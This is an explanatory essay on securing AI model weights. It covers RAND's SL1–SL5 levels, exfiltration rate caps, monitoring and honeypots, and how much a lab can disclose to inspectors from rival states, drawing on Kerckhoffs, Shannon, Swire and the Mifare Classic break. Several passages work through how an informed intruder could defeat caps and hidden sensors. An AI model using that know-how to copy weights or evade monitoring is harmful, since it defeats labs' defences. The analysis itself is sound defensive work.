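# Does showing outsiders how an AI lab is secured make it easier to rob?

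## What would an inspector learn about how an AI lab is protected?

AI lab security means protecting an AI developer's models and research from theft and sabotage. The main thing to protect is the model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. A language model answers a question by running the text through a long calculation, and the weights are the constants in that calculation. Training adjusts the weights, using thousands of specialised chips, until the model gives good answers. The finished weights are stored in very large files, so anyone who copies the files has the model.

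The developer bears nearly all the cost of a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost but needs chips to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). He also needs the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, which he may be able to infer from the weights themselves. He can then use the model without the developer's supervision. A customer who asks a hosted model for help with a weapon may be blocked by a filter or lose his account, but the developer cannot monitor or recall a copy on the thief's own machines. RAND's researchers count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most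 capable models of its time leaked permanently. Their notes point to models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Theft therefore matters to governments with no stake in the lab. Suppose two states agree that nobody may run a model above some level of capability without supervision. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's compliance. Scher and Thiergart think it is promising to keep the weights in a few known data centres and monitor those closely. A single stolen copy would defeat this scheme, because it could be run somewhere unmonitored. They therefore want very strong security around the weights, which the other party can verify. They acknowledge that this need may never arise. If the United States kept its lead through export controls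 on chips and tight security at its labs, it could govern frontier AI by domestic law, at least for a while. Someone would still have to check the labs' security, but it would not have to be a foreign inspector.

The people who would inspect AI labs still want better tools for the job. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank what the field needs, and it placed protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and their systems seventh in importance. Several of its authors disclose that they work for Irregular, a firm that sells such assessments, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact rank.

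### The parts of a lab's defences

A lab's security architecture is the set of machines, rules and people that protect its weights and secrets. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a simple plan that divides the machines into four zones. The computing zone has the chips that train and run models. The storage zone holds the data that the models use and produce. Users and administrators log in through the access zone, which also connects the site to outside networks. Administrators use the management zone to configure the machines, assign identities and monitor the other zones. An intruder may find the management zone as useful as the storage zone, because anyone who controls identities can give themselves permission to open almost anything. Guo and Tomlinson leave the fence, the building,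 the power and cooling equipment, the suppliers and the staff to a separate project, so a full inspection would have to cover those too.

An inspector would learn who can reach the weights. Researchers in many labs need them daily to fine-tune a model or study how it works. RAND proposes giving most of these researchers restricted access. In its middle level of security, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits what comes out, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 may make copies. Some of RAND's experts thought weights cannot be secure unless the total number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought a cut of that size unnecessary or unworkable.

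The channel that limits what comes out works because the files are so large. RAND describes a server that accepts any code a researcher sends but returns only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that speed, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. RAND advises labs to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller, because a copy that keeps only four bits of each number still performs decently and part of a model might already be dangerous. Stealing the model by this route alone would then take 28 years or less, which is still a long time to avoid detection.

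Monitoring systems record every contact with the weights. Software searches these records for odd patterns, such as a sudden jump in outgoing data, and staff check samples by hand. A lab may also plant honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights on a badly secured server that no employee has any reason to open, though many of RAND's experts think honeypots are ineffective. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring techniques that work in office networks may be infeasible in AI data centres because of the volume of data.

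### The RAND security levels

To compare labs' defences, governments and developers mostly use a scale from RAND's 2024 report. It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker that a lab at that level could probably stop. Each level also requires the measures of all the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers that the lab should stop | One measure that RAND adds at this level |
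|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A log of which account opened the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | An outside firm tries to break in |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | No more than 20 people can copy the weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware caps the speed at which data can leave |
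| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The weights sit on a completely isolated network or inside tamper-proof hardware |

RAND distinguishes SL4 from SL5 by how much the attacker prioritizes the operation. SL4 concerns operations that a leading state can mount more than 100 times a year, and SL5 concerns the few that such a state staffs with its best people and pursues most patiently. The SL5 definition is also looser. A lab at SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, whereas for SL5 RAND requires only a plausible claim that the lab can do so.

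The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND's team interviewed 32 specialists, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, estimated which attackers could carry out each, and assigned countermeasures to levels accordingly. The specialists largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels, with opinions ranging from the view that SL3 measures would hold off everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a passage in which one developer aligns its security levels with RAND's goals and principles but expressly not with the benchmark measures. An inspector who hears that such a lab is "at SL2" therefore learns which attackers it hopes to stop, but little about how it tries to stop them.

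In 2024 RAND (Nevo and colleagues) wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Nevo has since called for a national programme to achieve it, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that draws on engineers from AI labs, government and data centre companies, began in March 2025 and published a first draft standard a year later. That draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an opponent equivalent to 1,000 people with several years and up to $1 billion. It proposes defending against that opponent with "weight enclaves", each within a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues hope to make SL5 attainable by 2028 or 2029. They list as open questions whether a private company can vet its staff well enough and whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between two sites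 against a state.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more confident. It contains a design for SL5 facilities that RAND says builders could construct today with proven technologies. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because RAND's August design is for inference, the running of finished models. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect the places where researchers train models and experiment on them, and people who experiment on models need far more freedom than people who only ask them questions.

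For lower levels of the scale, the agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) lists talks on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and on a framework for AI data centres from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft by Guo and Tomlinson, whose comment period closed on 25 September 2026, is groundwork for official guidelines of that sort. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's own scheme beyond model weights, adding five levels for the know-how that makes models better. Some of that know-how can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which makes it risky to take foreign inspectors past researchers' desks, whatever they came to see.

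### Six kinds of security information

Suppose an inspector spends a week at a lab that claims to meet SL3. Much of what she could ask for would be design principles and standards, the general rules the lab follows when it builds its defences. For example, she might read that two people must approve every change to sensitive code. RAND published that rule in 2024, so attackers can already look it up.

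The inspector could also ask for the network layout, meaning which machines exist and how they connect. A useful diagram would be specific enough to show, for example, that one maintenance server connects to both the office network and the storage that holds the weights.

The inspector would also learn about patch levels and known flaws. A patch level is the record of which security fixes the lab has installed on which machines, so it also shows which known flaws remain open. SL3 requires the lab to install critical fixes on its production systems within seven days. To check this, the inspector would want to see the record, which might show that a certain server is three weeks behind. SL3 also requires a risk register, a log of the security risks that the lab has found in its own systems. Old flaws can lead to serious breaches. According to RAND, the breach of LastPass, a company that stores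 people's passwords, started from a flaw on an employee's personal computer for which a fix had existed for more than two years.

An inspector may learn the lab's monitoring coverage, meaning what its detection systems watch and what they miss. For example, she may learn that software examines everything that leaves the storage zone but only a sample of the traffic among the training machines, because there is too much to examine it all. The unexamined traffic is a monitoring blind spot, which is a place, time or kind of activity that the detection systems do not cover. Labs sometimes hide such facts from their own employees. At SL4, RAND recommends several monitoring systems that most employees cannot see.

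Staffing information covers how many people guard and handle the weights, who they are and what each may do. RAND's public figures for SL3 include a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger. The names of the 20 people who can copy the weights are more sensitive, because RAND's list of ways to steal a model includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates.

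Finally, there are keys and passwords, such as the key that decrypts the stored weights. The inspector could check that the lab keeps this key in a proper key management system without seeing the key itself.

### Three audiences

How much harm this information could do depends on who gets it. Anything a lab publishes, voluntarily or because the law requires it, is available to every intelligence service in the world the same day. RAND's researchers accept that developers hold some security information that they cannot responsibly share with outsiders.

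A domestic regulator or a hired auditor can see much more. At SL3, RAND wants an elite outside team to attack the lab after being given the system's design, its code and employee credentials, which cover several of the six kinds at once. At SL4, RAND tells the lab to treat important details of its weight security system as sensitive and not to discuss them outside secure places. A lab can do both if the testers keep quiet, and a domestic tester has strong reasons to, because he is bound by a contract that a court in the same country can enforce.

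A verifying state, meaning a government that checks whether another state's AI developers are secure, can promise confidentiality by treaty, but the lab has no court to go to if the state breaks that promise. The state may also be a rival, and if it is a leading cyber power, it is among the attackers that RAND's SL4 and SL5 are meant to defend against. Such a state may already have a stock of zero-days, software flaws for which no fix is yet available, and lack only the knowledge of where to use them. Even if the government acts in good faith, a third party could steal its files on what the inspectors saw.

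Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in cryptography, a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. If a whole lab, with thousands of machines and employees who get tired, could meet that standard, an inspector could learn everything except the keys and passwords without weakening its security. If it can't, which of these things can the lab show a rival state, and in how much detail, to prove that its weights are safe without making them easier to steal?

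## What does Kerckhoffs's principle claim, and does it hold for a whole organisation?

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published an article on military ciphers in 1883. A cipher scrambles a message using a method, which is the general procedure, and a key, which is a setting that the sender and receiver agree on. Julius Caesar's method was to replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, and his key was the number of places.

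Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders would share for an indefinite time:

1. The enemy cannot break it in practice, even if it is not mathematically unbreakable.
2. It "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble".
3. Its users can remember the key without written notes, and can change it whenever they like.
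4. It works by telegraph.
5. It is portable, and one person can operate it.
6. It is easy to use, with no mental strain and no long list of rules.

Cryptographers now call the second requirement Kerckhoffs's principle. The English wording comes from *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023). The French wording is a little broader because it refers to a system that may fall into the enemy's hands, which covers loss as well as theft.

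Kerckhoffs argued for his principle from the way armies work, though textbooks usually present it as a rule about mathematics. By "secrecy" he meant the secrecy of the tables, codebooks and machines that soldiers carried, as opposed to the key. The French army mostly gave ciphers only to commanders-in-chief, while some generals wanted every column and outpost to have one. Kerckhoffs pointed out that if hundreds of men hold a codebook that must stay secret, the army may lose the secret in any engagement one of them fights in, even if no clerk takes a bribe. For that reason alone he would have scrapped the codebook then in use. Guillot, in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire*, likewise stresses how much of Kerckhoffs's article deals with the telegraph's effect on the organisation of the army's cipher services.

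The American mathematician Claude Shannon later made the principle precise. In his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, he assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He defined a system as a set of reversible ways to transform a message, each with a probability that the sender will choose it. The key picks one of them. The enemy knows the whole set and all the probabilities, and the only thing the enemy doesn't know is which one the key picks. If the set contains only one transformation, there is no secrecy, because anyone who knows the system can reverse it.

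Shannon expected the objection that codebreakers often do not know which cipher they face. He replied that the type of cipher can be treated as an extra part of the key. If the enemy knows that the sender uses one of three equally likely types, he has to do at most three times the work. Adding two binary digits to the key would make him do four times the work, so hiding the type is worth less than two digits. Shannon also replied that a sender should expect the enemy to discover even an entirely new system eventually.

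### Two reasons to rely on keys

The first argument for the principle is that a key is easier to replace than a design. After a key leaks, its users can choose another and keep the same equipment, but replacing a leaked design means inventing a new one, building it and getting it to everybody who used the old one. In *Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten adds that users can have different keys, so a leaked key exposes only one user. He also points out that a defender who picks keys at random can calculate how long an attacker would need to guess one, but nobody can calculate this for a secret design because nobody knows how likely the attacker is to think of it.

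Petitcolas concludes from the second and third requirements that any security system should have few secrets, and that its owners should be able to replace them easily. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, complain that people often forget the part of the third requirement about changing keys. Kerckhoffs called the ability to change keys essential, but thought it unwise to count on soldiers doing so in the confusion of a long campaign. If nobody changes a key, it loses much of its advantage over a secret design.

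The second argument is that friendly experts find the flaws in an open design. The Mifare Classic, a contactless card made by the Dutch company NXP, shows what can happen without their review. Transport systems such as London's used it for tickets, and many offices used it to open doors. The card protected its data with a cipher called Crypto-1, whose design NXP kept secret. Nohl, Evans and colleagues report in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* that the design stayed secret for 14 years, although more than a billion cards used it.

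Nohl and his colleagues recovered the cipher from the chip itself. They dissolved the plastic card in acetone for about half an hour, then polished the chip down layer by layer with fine sandpaper or a polishing emulsion. They photographed each layer through an ordinary optical microscope and wrote software to recognise the roughly 70 types of logic gate in the pictures. They found the cipher next to a circuit that generated random numbers. Each exchange between a card and a reader uses new random numbers so that an eavesdropper cannot reuse an old exchange. But the card's sequence repeated every 0.6 seconds and restarted from the same point whenever the card powered up, so an attacker who timed his request correctly could get the same number every time. The designers had added extra circuitry to reset the sequence. An outside reviewer would probably have noticed this weakness in an afternoon,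 and Nohl and his colleagues blame the lack of such review for the card's weaknesses.

The protection collapsed quickly once the first findings were out. On 29 February 2008 a report for the Dutch government confirmed them but concluded that the country's planned ticketing system would probably stay secure for another two years, according to Nohl's *Cryptanalysis of Crypto-1*. One week later, on 7 March, a team at Radboud University Nijmegen announced that it could recover the keys (*Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*, 2008). In *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2008) describe a device they built for about €40 that imitates a card. From one or two attempts to log in to a genuine reader, they could calculate the secret key in less than a second on ordinary hardware. NXP asked a court to stop them publishing. The judge refused on 18 July, and his ruling, which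 Silicon Semiconductor quotes, attributed the damage to the sale of a faulty chip.

The case supports the principle, with some qualifications. Secrecy was not the only fault. The key was just 48 bits long, so Nohl and colleagues could try every possible key in under 50 minutes on an array of 64 programmable chips. A longer key would have made that impossible. Fourteen years is also a long time for a secret to protect a bus ticket, although a thief who worked out the cipher earlier would have had no reason to announce it. But when the secret failed, it failed everywhere at once. Garcia and colleagues cite NXP's figure of about 200 million Classic cards in use, and no one could fix them by changing their keys.

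### Relying on a secret and keeping one

People often shorten Kerckhoffs's principle to "no security through obscurity", meaning that a defender should not rely on an attacker's ignorance of how the defence works. In a post for CITP, Felten argues that this doesn't require a defender to publish everything, as some people assume. Replying to the legal scholar Peter Swire, who had asked when secrecy helps a defender, he says that nobody can avoid secrets altogether but everyone should be careful about which ones they rely on. His example is a troopship crossing an ocean, whose route the navy has to keep secret because it can't encrypt a ship.

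The computer security researcher Steven Bellovin made the same correction in a 2009 letter to RISKS Digest, a long-running mailing list about computer failures. He wrote that Kerckhoffs required a system to be safe even if the enemy gets hold of it, and did not advocate publishing it. This is true of Kerckhoffs's second requirement, but not quite of his whole article. He later urged the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, that students could describe to anyone and that neighbouring countries could copy. He wanted openness partly because officers who had studied how to break ciphers would make fewer mistakes with their own.

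Bellovin had earlier sounded closer to those who favour publishing everything. In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, a short draft for the body that sets the internet's technical standards, Bellovin and Bush (2002) argued that hiding flaws makes people less likely to repair them and criminals more likely to exploit them. But they also asked for "open but prudent" discussion, in which whoever finds a flaw gives the manufacturer a short time to prepare a fix before telling everyone else.

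Their argument also depends on there being many users. Publishing a flaw in a product warns the product's owners, who can then protect themselves. An AI lab's internal network has only one owner, so if the lab announces a flaw in one of its servers, it warns no one who needs to know.

### What counts as a key in an AI lab

The distinction between method and key also works outside cryptography. In *Dead drops and security through obscurity*, Miessler applies it to two spies who hide documents for each other in a large public place. Every counter-intelligence service knows this method. The spies depend only on keeping the location secret, which serves as their key, and they can change it next time.

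Suppose a lab stores a model in 2 terabytes of files and caps all traffic leaving its storage zone at 10 megabits a second. Some labs say publicly that they use this type of limit. Copying out all 16 trillion bits would take 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days. Thefts of this size do happen. The RISKS Digest issue with Bellovin's letter also carried a news report that spies had copied several terabytes of design data on an American fighter jet after getting in through contractors' networks.

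An intruder who knows about the cap still needs 18.5 days to copy those files, but the knowledge helps him plan. He will shrink the files first, and if he can make them ten times smaller, as RAND advises labs to assume, he needs less than two days. The lab should therefore have set the cap at 1 megabit a second, which brings the time back to 18.5 days. The intruder will also look for a connection the cap does not cover, or for the password of an administrator who can raise it. So the lab can safely reveal the cap only if it covers every connection out of its network. The password is an ordinary key, which the lab can change in minutes.

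Suppose traffic from the storage zone can leave the building by three exits, and the lab has hidden a sensor on one of them to detect stolen weights. An intruder who does not know which exit is monitored has a one-in-three chance of choosing it. If he learns where the sensor is, he can use another exit and his risk of detection falls to zero, even though the sensor still works. Shannon left this kind of concealment out of his theory and called it "primarily a psychological problem".

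The lab can do better by treating the sensor's location as a key and moving the sensor to a randomly chosen exit every midnight. The intruder may know this rule, as long as he does not know the day's choice. If the theft takes 18.5 days, he must pick an unwatched exit on at least 19 different days. His chance is two-thirds to the 19th power, or about 1 in 2,200. If he can shrink the files and the lab has left the cap at 10 megabits, he may need only two days, which raises his chance to 4 in 9. The calculation assumes that he cannot look up where the sensor is today, but an intruder who has taken over the management zone might be able to.

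The example suggests judging any piece of security information by how quickly and cheaply the lab could replace it if it leaked today. A password is easy to replace, and so is the location of a sensor that the lab can move overnight. A network layout is much harder, because the lab might need months to rearrange its machines while researchers are trying to use them. The names of the 20 people who can copy the weights are harder still. The lab could move those people to other jobs and train new ones, but a foreign intelligence service would still know whom to approach about how the system works. Some secrets need no replacement because they expire. The troopship's route is worthless once the ship has docked, and the date on which a lab plans to move its weights to another building is worthless once the move is over.

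One weakness of the test is that a lab may not know about a leak. A soldier usually notices when a codebook is missing, but an intelligence service can copy a network diagram and leave the original in place. A lab therefore has to change its keys on a schedule, even when it doesn't suspect a leak. Kerckhoffs's doubts about soldiers in a long campaign apply equally to busy engineers.

### Mistakes that nobody knows about

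A cipher is small enough to examine as a whole, and this is where the comparison with an organisation is weakest. Nohl and colleagues estimate that the cryptography on the Mifare card takes up the equivalent of about 400 simple logic gates. An expert can study every gate, and the cipher will be the same next year. A lab has thousands of machines running software that other companies wrote, and its staff make changes every day. At any moment, some of those machines are set up wrongly in ways nobody at the lab knows about. An attacker with a full description of the network could search it for these mistakes without touching a machine or setting off an alarm.

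Fred Cohen, a security consultant, raised this objection in RISKS Digest. He asked how many readers would give him everything that everyone in their organisation knew about it, order him to do harm, and expect him to do no better than he would without the information. Presumably none would. Cohen added that few programs are specified exactly enough for anyone to check whether they meet their specification. He also found that most organisations can't or won't pay for the assurance that would make full disclosure safe. In his view, obscurity is often the only reasonable way to reduce a risk.

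The argument that friendly experts will find the flaws in a published design is also weaker for a lab than for a cipher. Cryptographers study a widely used cipher because millions of people depend on it and because breaking it would earn them a reputation. They have much less reason to study one company's network, and whatever they found might be out of date within weeks. In his letter, Bellovin similarly argued that publishing a program's code makes it safer only if enough competent and well-meaning people read it, and he noted that serious flaws had survived for years in code that anyone could inspect.

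Cohen is right that information helps an attacker, but that does not mean a lab should plan on the attacker lacking it. Shannon called the assumption that the enemy knows the system "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", and it is at least as realistic for a lab as for a cipher. Engineers leave for competitors, contractors keep copies of diagrams, and an earlier intruder may already have mapped the network. If a lab's defences work only against an outsider who knows nothing, they may all fail once a single administrator starts helping an attacker.

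Planning for an informed attacker also protects the lab against mistakes it doesn't know it has made. The outbound cap applies however an intruder gets in. Even someone who enters through an unknown flaw needs 18.5 days to copy the files, which gives the lab a chance to notice him. A lab with such limits can also keep its diagrams secret to make the attacker's work harder.

Kerckhoffs's principle holds for an organisation as a rule about design. It requires a lab to build defences that would survive exposure. Exposure could still do harm, because the lab can never be sure that it has followed the rule perfectly. Kerckhoffs treated secrecy as a matter of degree. In a closing line that Guillot quotes, he wrote that a cipher's value in war is inversely proportional to the secrecy it requires. Likewise, a lab that depends on five secrets is in a better position than one that depends on fifty,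 though neither could safely publish everything.

The problem is harder when a state does the verifying. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* notes that whoever audits a cipher needs its full details, even when the public does not. A hired auditor who finds a mistake in a lab's network reports it to the lab, which fixes it. An inspector from a rival state may have orders to report it only to her own government, which could save it for later use. The lab would then have taken the risk of an open review without getting the repairs. The inspector could still ask which secrets the lab would have to replace after a leak and how long each replacement would take. The lab could answer in general terms without revealing the secrets, and a long list of slow replacements would be a bad sign.

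## When does keeping a defence secret help the defender?

Programmers like to say that there is no security through obscurity, but Americans in the Second World War learned that loose lips sink ships. After working on encryption and computer security policy in the Clinton White House, the legal scholar Peter Swire spent the next few years trying to work out when each slogan is right.

### The covered pit and the hidden camera

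*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire 2001) begins with ways to defend a fort or a house. A high wall needs no secrecy, because attackers can see it from far away and decide whether to attack. A pit covered with leaves works only if attackers don't know about it. A trespasser who comes up the path at night will probably fall in. But if he jumps clear, he will avoid the pit next time, and if he falls in with a radio, he will warn his friends.

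Swire concludes that the value of a secret depends on how many times attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and how easily they can tell one another. Secrecy therefore helps most when each attack is, in effect, a first attack. Much of computer security isn't like that, because a hacker anywhere in the world can send thousands of probes at a firewall, the barrier that filters traffic into a network. Swire notes that the US military was then reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers, so a defensive trick that worked only ten times would not protect them for long.

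A defender can make later attacks resemble first ones by filling in the old pits and digging new ones at random, so that attackers can't rely on what they learned before. A lab can do the same by moving a hidden sensor every night. But these changes take work, and the defender's own staff have to keep up with them. Swire, who had to learn a new password every 90 days in his government job, recommends changing a defence only when the benefit outweighs the burden.

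Unlike a pit, a hidden camera can work without revealing itself. A burglar may visit the same house many times and never learn that the owner is filming him. He finds out only if the owner publishes the pictures, and he may then be able to work out the camera's position from their angle. British codebreakers faced this problem in 1917, when they deciphered a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. They wanted the Americans to read it without the Germans learning that Britain could break their codes, so they made the telegram appear to have leaked in Mexico. Attackers can try a computer network many times with little effort, which weakens the case for hiding how a firewall works. Swire treats surveillance as an exception because attackers learn little about it however often they try.

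### Help for attackers, help for defenders

Disclosure can also help defenders, by showing them a flaw they can fix or a good method they can copy. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) distinguishes four cases by how much a disclosure helps defenders and how much it helps attackers.

| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain | Open source |
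| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

In the open source case, programmers publish their code because they expect attackers to learn little from it and expert readers to improve it. In the military case, the defenders already know who is on their side and have a chain of command that can order repairs, so publication would mostly help the enemy. Information sharing is the hardest case to judge. A bank robbed in a new way could help protect other banks by describing the method, but more thieves might also hear about it. In the public domain case, disclosure makes little difference to anyone, as with a street map that every shop sells.

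An AI lab holds several of these kinds of information. RAND's two-person rule for code changes is already in the public domain. Details of a new attack could help other labs defend themselves. The layout of the lab's network belongs in the military case, because the engineers who maintain it can already see it and don't need the lab to publish it.

Barry Fitzgerald, who read a draft of the article, thought that the two slogans conflict less than Swire supposed. He pointed out that advocates of free software want people to see the code of programs they receive, but someone who modifies a program and keeps it to himself doesn't have to show anyone the code. Swire called this "a really thoughtful critique". By Fitzgerald's reasoning, an AI lab doesn't betray the open source tradition by hiding its internal network, since it never gave the network to anyone.

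### Objections from practitioners

Fitzgerald was replying on Full Disclosure, a mailing list for people who find and publish security flaws, where Swire had posted his draft. Another reader, Dave Aitel, worked at the security firm Immunity. Aitel (2004), in *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity*, called the draft "academic fluff" by someone who had never written an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. He objected in particular to Swire's example of a booby-trapped program that freezes for good if a hacker pokes around in the wrong part of it. Swire thought a hacker with only one copy would be afraid to experiment.

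Swire asked what was wrong with this, and Aitel explained that a researcher controls the program he is studying. If it freezes, he restores it to an earlier state and tries again, so he never needs a second copy. Swire admitted he could have written the example better, but said some programs run only on other people's machines, where a hacker may not get a second chance. He also claimed Aitel had confirmed his main point, that the number of attempts is what matters. Aitel denied it. He had used "attacking" a program to mean analysing it for flaws, whereas Swire seemed to mean striking at a computer on somebody's network.

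Aitel's distinction matters for AI labs because attackers can obtain much of the commercial software a lab uses and study it at home for as long as they like without the lab noticing. They can normally study the lab's own arrangement of machines only by getting into it, where each probe might give them away. Swire suggested that hidden traps would work well in an air defence system because an enemy cannot rehearse a full attack on it. A lab could lose this advantage by disclosing a network diagram and a list of the software on each machine, even with no passwords, because attackers may be able to build a copy and practise on it.

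Aitel also complained that Swire never defined what makes secrecy "effective" and offered nothing testable. He was right about the lack of measurement, because Swire ranks his factors only as high or low. A defender can use Swire's model to estimate whether a disclosure will help or hurt, but not by how much.

In *Swire on Disclosure*, Adam Shostack pointed out that a defender has to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt, and will make bad decisions if the estimate is too low. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard. Shostack also described three markets for information about flaws: a public one, a restricted one in which trusted organisations exchange reports, and an underground one whose quality is hard to judge. An AI lab has the same difficulty judging what foreign intelligence services already know.

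### Is security like poker?

In *Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011), the computer scientist Dusko Pavlovic went further than Swire and disputed Kerckhoffs's principle itself. He used a distinction from game theory between a player's secrets and a player's type. In poker, a player's secrets are her cards, and her type includes her habits and appetite for risk. In a game of imperfect information, players know each other's types but not each other's secrets. In a game of incomplete information, they don't know the types either.

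Pavlovic compares a lock's mechanism to a type and its key to a secret. On this view, assuming that the enemy knows the system means treating security as a game of imperfect information. Pavlovic thinks it is a game of incomplete information, in which defenders can improve their odds by studying the attacker's methods and hiding their own. For example, a child-proof lock usually has no key and works only because toddlers do not understand the mechanism.

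To illustrate the idea, he describes a game in which an attacker and a defender have equal forces spread along borders of equal length. Each player can see whatever lies between any two points he holds. If the defender pulls his territory into a compact circle and only reacts to attacks, the attacker surrounds him, sees where he is weakest and breaks through. If the defender instead gives up a little ground, he can draw the attacker into a pocket where he can see each move coming. The defender then wins in the long run, if he started with enough ground.

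Pavlovic calls this a toy model, and it assumes the attacker takes every bait. He credits the defender's success to what the defender learns about the attacker, so the game is better evidence for surveillance than for secrecy. He says only that hiding one's own type would help "if confirmed".

He also concedes that reverse engineering, working out a design from the finished product, is easy enough that nobody should rely on its difficulty. He therefore assumes for the rest of the paper that the attacker can read the system's code, and asks whether a designer could make an attack very hard to devise, even if it would be easy to carry out. As an extreme case, he imagines a system that nobody could break without also solving a famous mathematical problem with a $1 million prize. If a thief used the attack to empty a bank account, the proof would be worth more than the stolen money. Such a system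 would satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, because its owner could publish the whole design.

### A guard and two storerooms

A smaller game shows more precisely which secrets matter. An owner has two storerooms, with goods worth 3 in the first and 1 in the second, and one guard, who can cover only one room a day. A thief chooses one room and gets everything in it, or nothing if the guard is there. An AI lab might have the same problem if its one analyst can closely watch only one of two networks.

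Suppose the owner draws lots each morning to decide which storeroom to guard, with a 75 per cent chance of choosing the first and a 25 per cent chance of choosing the second. A thief who goes to the first storeroom finds it unguarded 25 per cent of the time, so he gains 0.75 on average (a quarter of 3). If he goes to the second, he finds it unguarded 75 per cent of the time and again gains 0.75 on average (three quarters of 1). The owner can publish the percentages because they do not help the thief choose.

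If the thief sees the day's roster, he always goes to the unguarded room. He takes 1 on three days out of four and 3 on the fourth, so his average gain doubles to 1.5. An owner who knows that the rosters leak should guard the first storeroom every day instead of drawing lots, because the thief can then take only 1 a day.

| Owner's policy | Thief's average gain if the roster stays secret | Thief's average gain if the roster leaks |
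|---|---|---|
| First storeroom on 75% of days | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| First storeroom every day | 1 | 1 |

The owner may not know whether the roster leaks. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it does, she loses 0.9 on average by drawing lots, which is still less than the 1 she loses by keeping the guard at the first storeroom. The two policies are equally good when the chance of a leak is one in three, and above that the fixed guard is better. A random defence is therefore worth using only if the owner can keep the day's choice reasonably secret.

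The game also supports Swire's point about repeated attacks. Suppose the owner draws lots once, with the same odds, and leaves the guard in that room for good. The thief still gains 0.75 on average from his first attempt. After that he knows where the guard is, just as attackers know where a covered pit is once someone has fallen in. If the owner restocks the rooms, the thief gains 1.5 from each later visit.

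These averages are useful to a shopkeeper who expects many small losses. An AI lab can't undo the theft of its weights, so it would care more about the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. This makes leaks of the day's roster even more serious.

### When it pays to look strong

The example has so far assumed that an attempt costs the thief nothing. Suppose instead that each attempt costs him 0.8 in equipment and risk. If he knows that the guard covers the first storeroom on 75 per cent of days, he expects to take 0.75, which is less than the attempt costs, so he stays at home. If he doesn't know the policy, he might guess that the guard divides her time equally, expect 1.5 from the first storeroom, and attack it. He would actually take only 0.75 on average, but the owner would still lose that amount. In this case the owner does better by announcing the policy than by hiding it.

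An owner with no guard at all could make the same announcement, so the thief needs some way to check it. He could look at last year's rosters and see that the guard covered the first storeroom on about three days in four. If the owner really drew lots, the old rosters would not help the thief predict tomorrow's. A verifying state might likewise be able to check a lab's past choices without seeing today's, although old records can reveal other things, such as the guards' names.

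A defender can also deter attackers by announcing what it will do after an attack. eWeek's *How Sharing Thwarts Hacks* reports that Stuart Schechter and Michael Smith of Harvard expect attackers who exploit flaws in off-the-shelf software to avoid a company known to share data about attacks with other firms or the police. Finding such a flaw takes time and sometimes money, so an attacker does not want to waste the flaw on a victim who will warn everyone else. An AI lab could publicly commit to sharing attack data without describing its defences. This would discourage an attacker who wanted to reuse a flaw elsewhere, but a state that valued the weights highly enough might use the flaw anyway.

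### What an AI lab can hope to hide

By Swire's factors, an AI lab has good reasons for secrecy. Its network is unique, so an attacker learns little about its layout by breaking into other companies. Few organisations could seriously threaten a lab at SL4 or SL5, and they don't share their discoveries publicly. A serious attempt is also expensive and may use up a zero-day, because the software's maker can fix the flaw for everyone if the lab notices the attack. The attacker will probably get few attempts, so each one is fairly close to a first attack.

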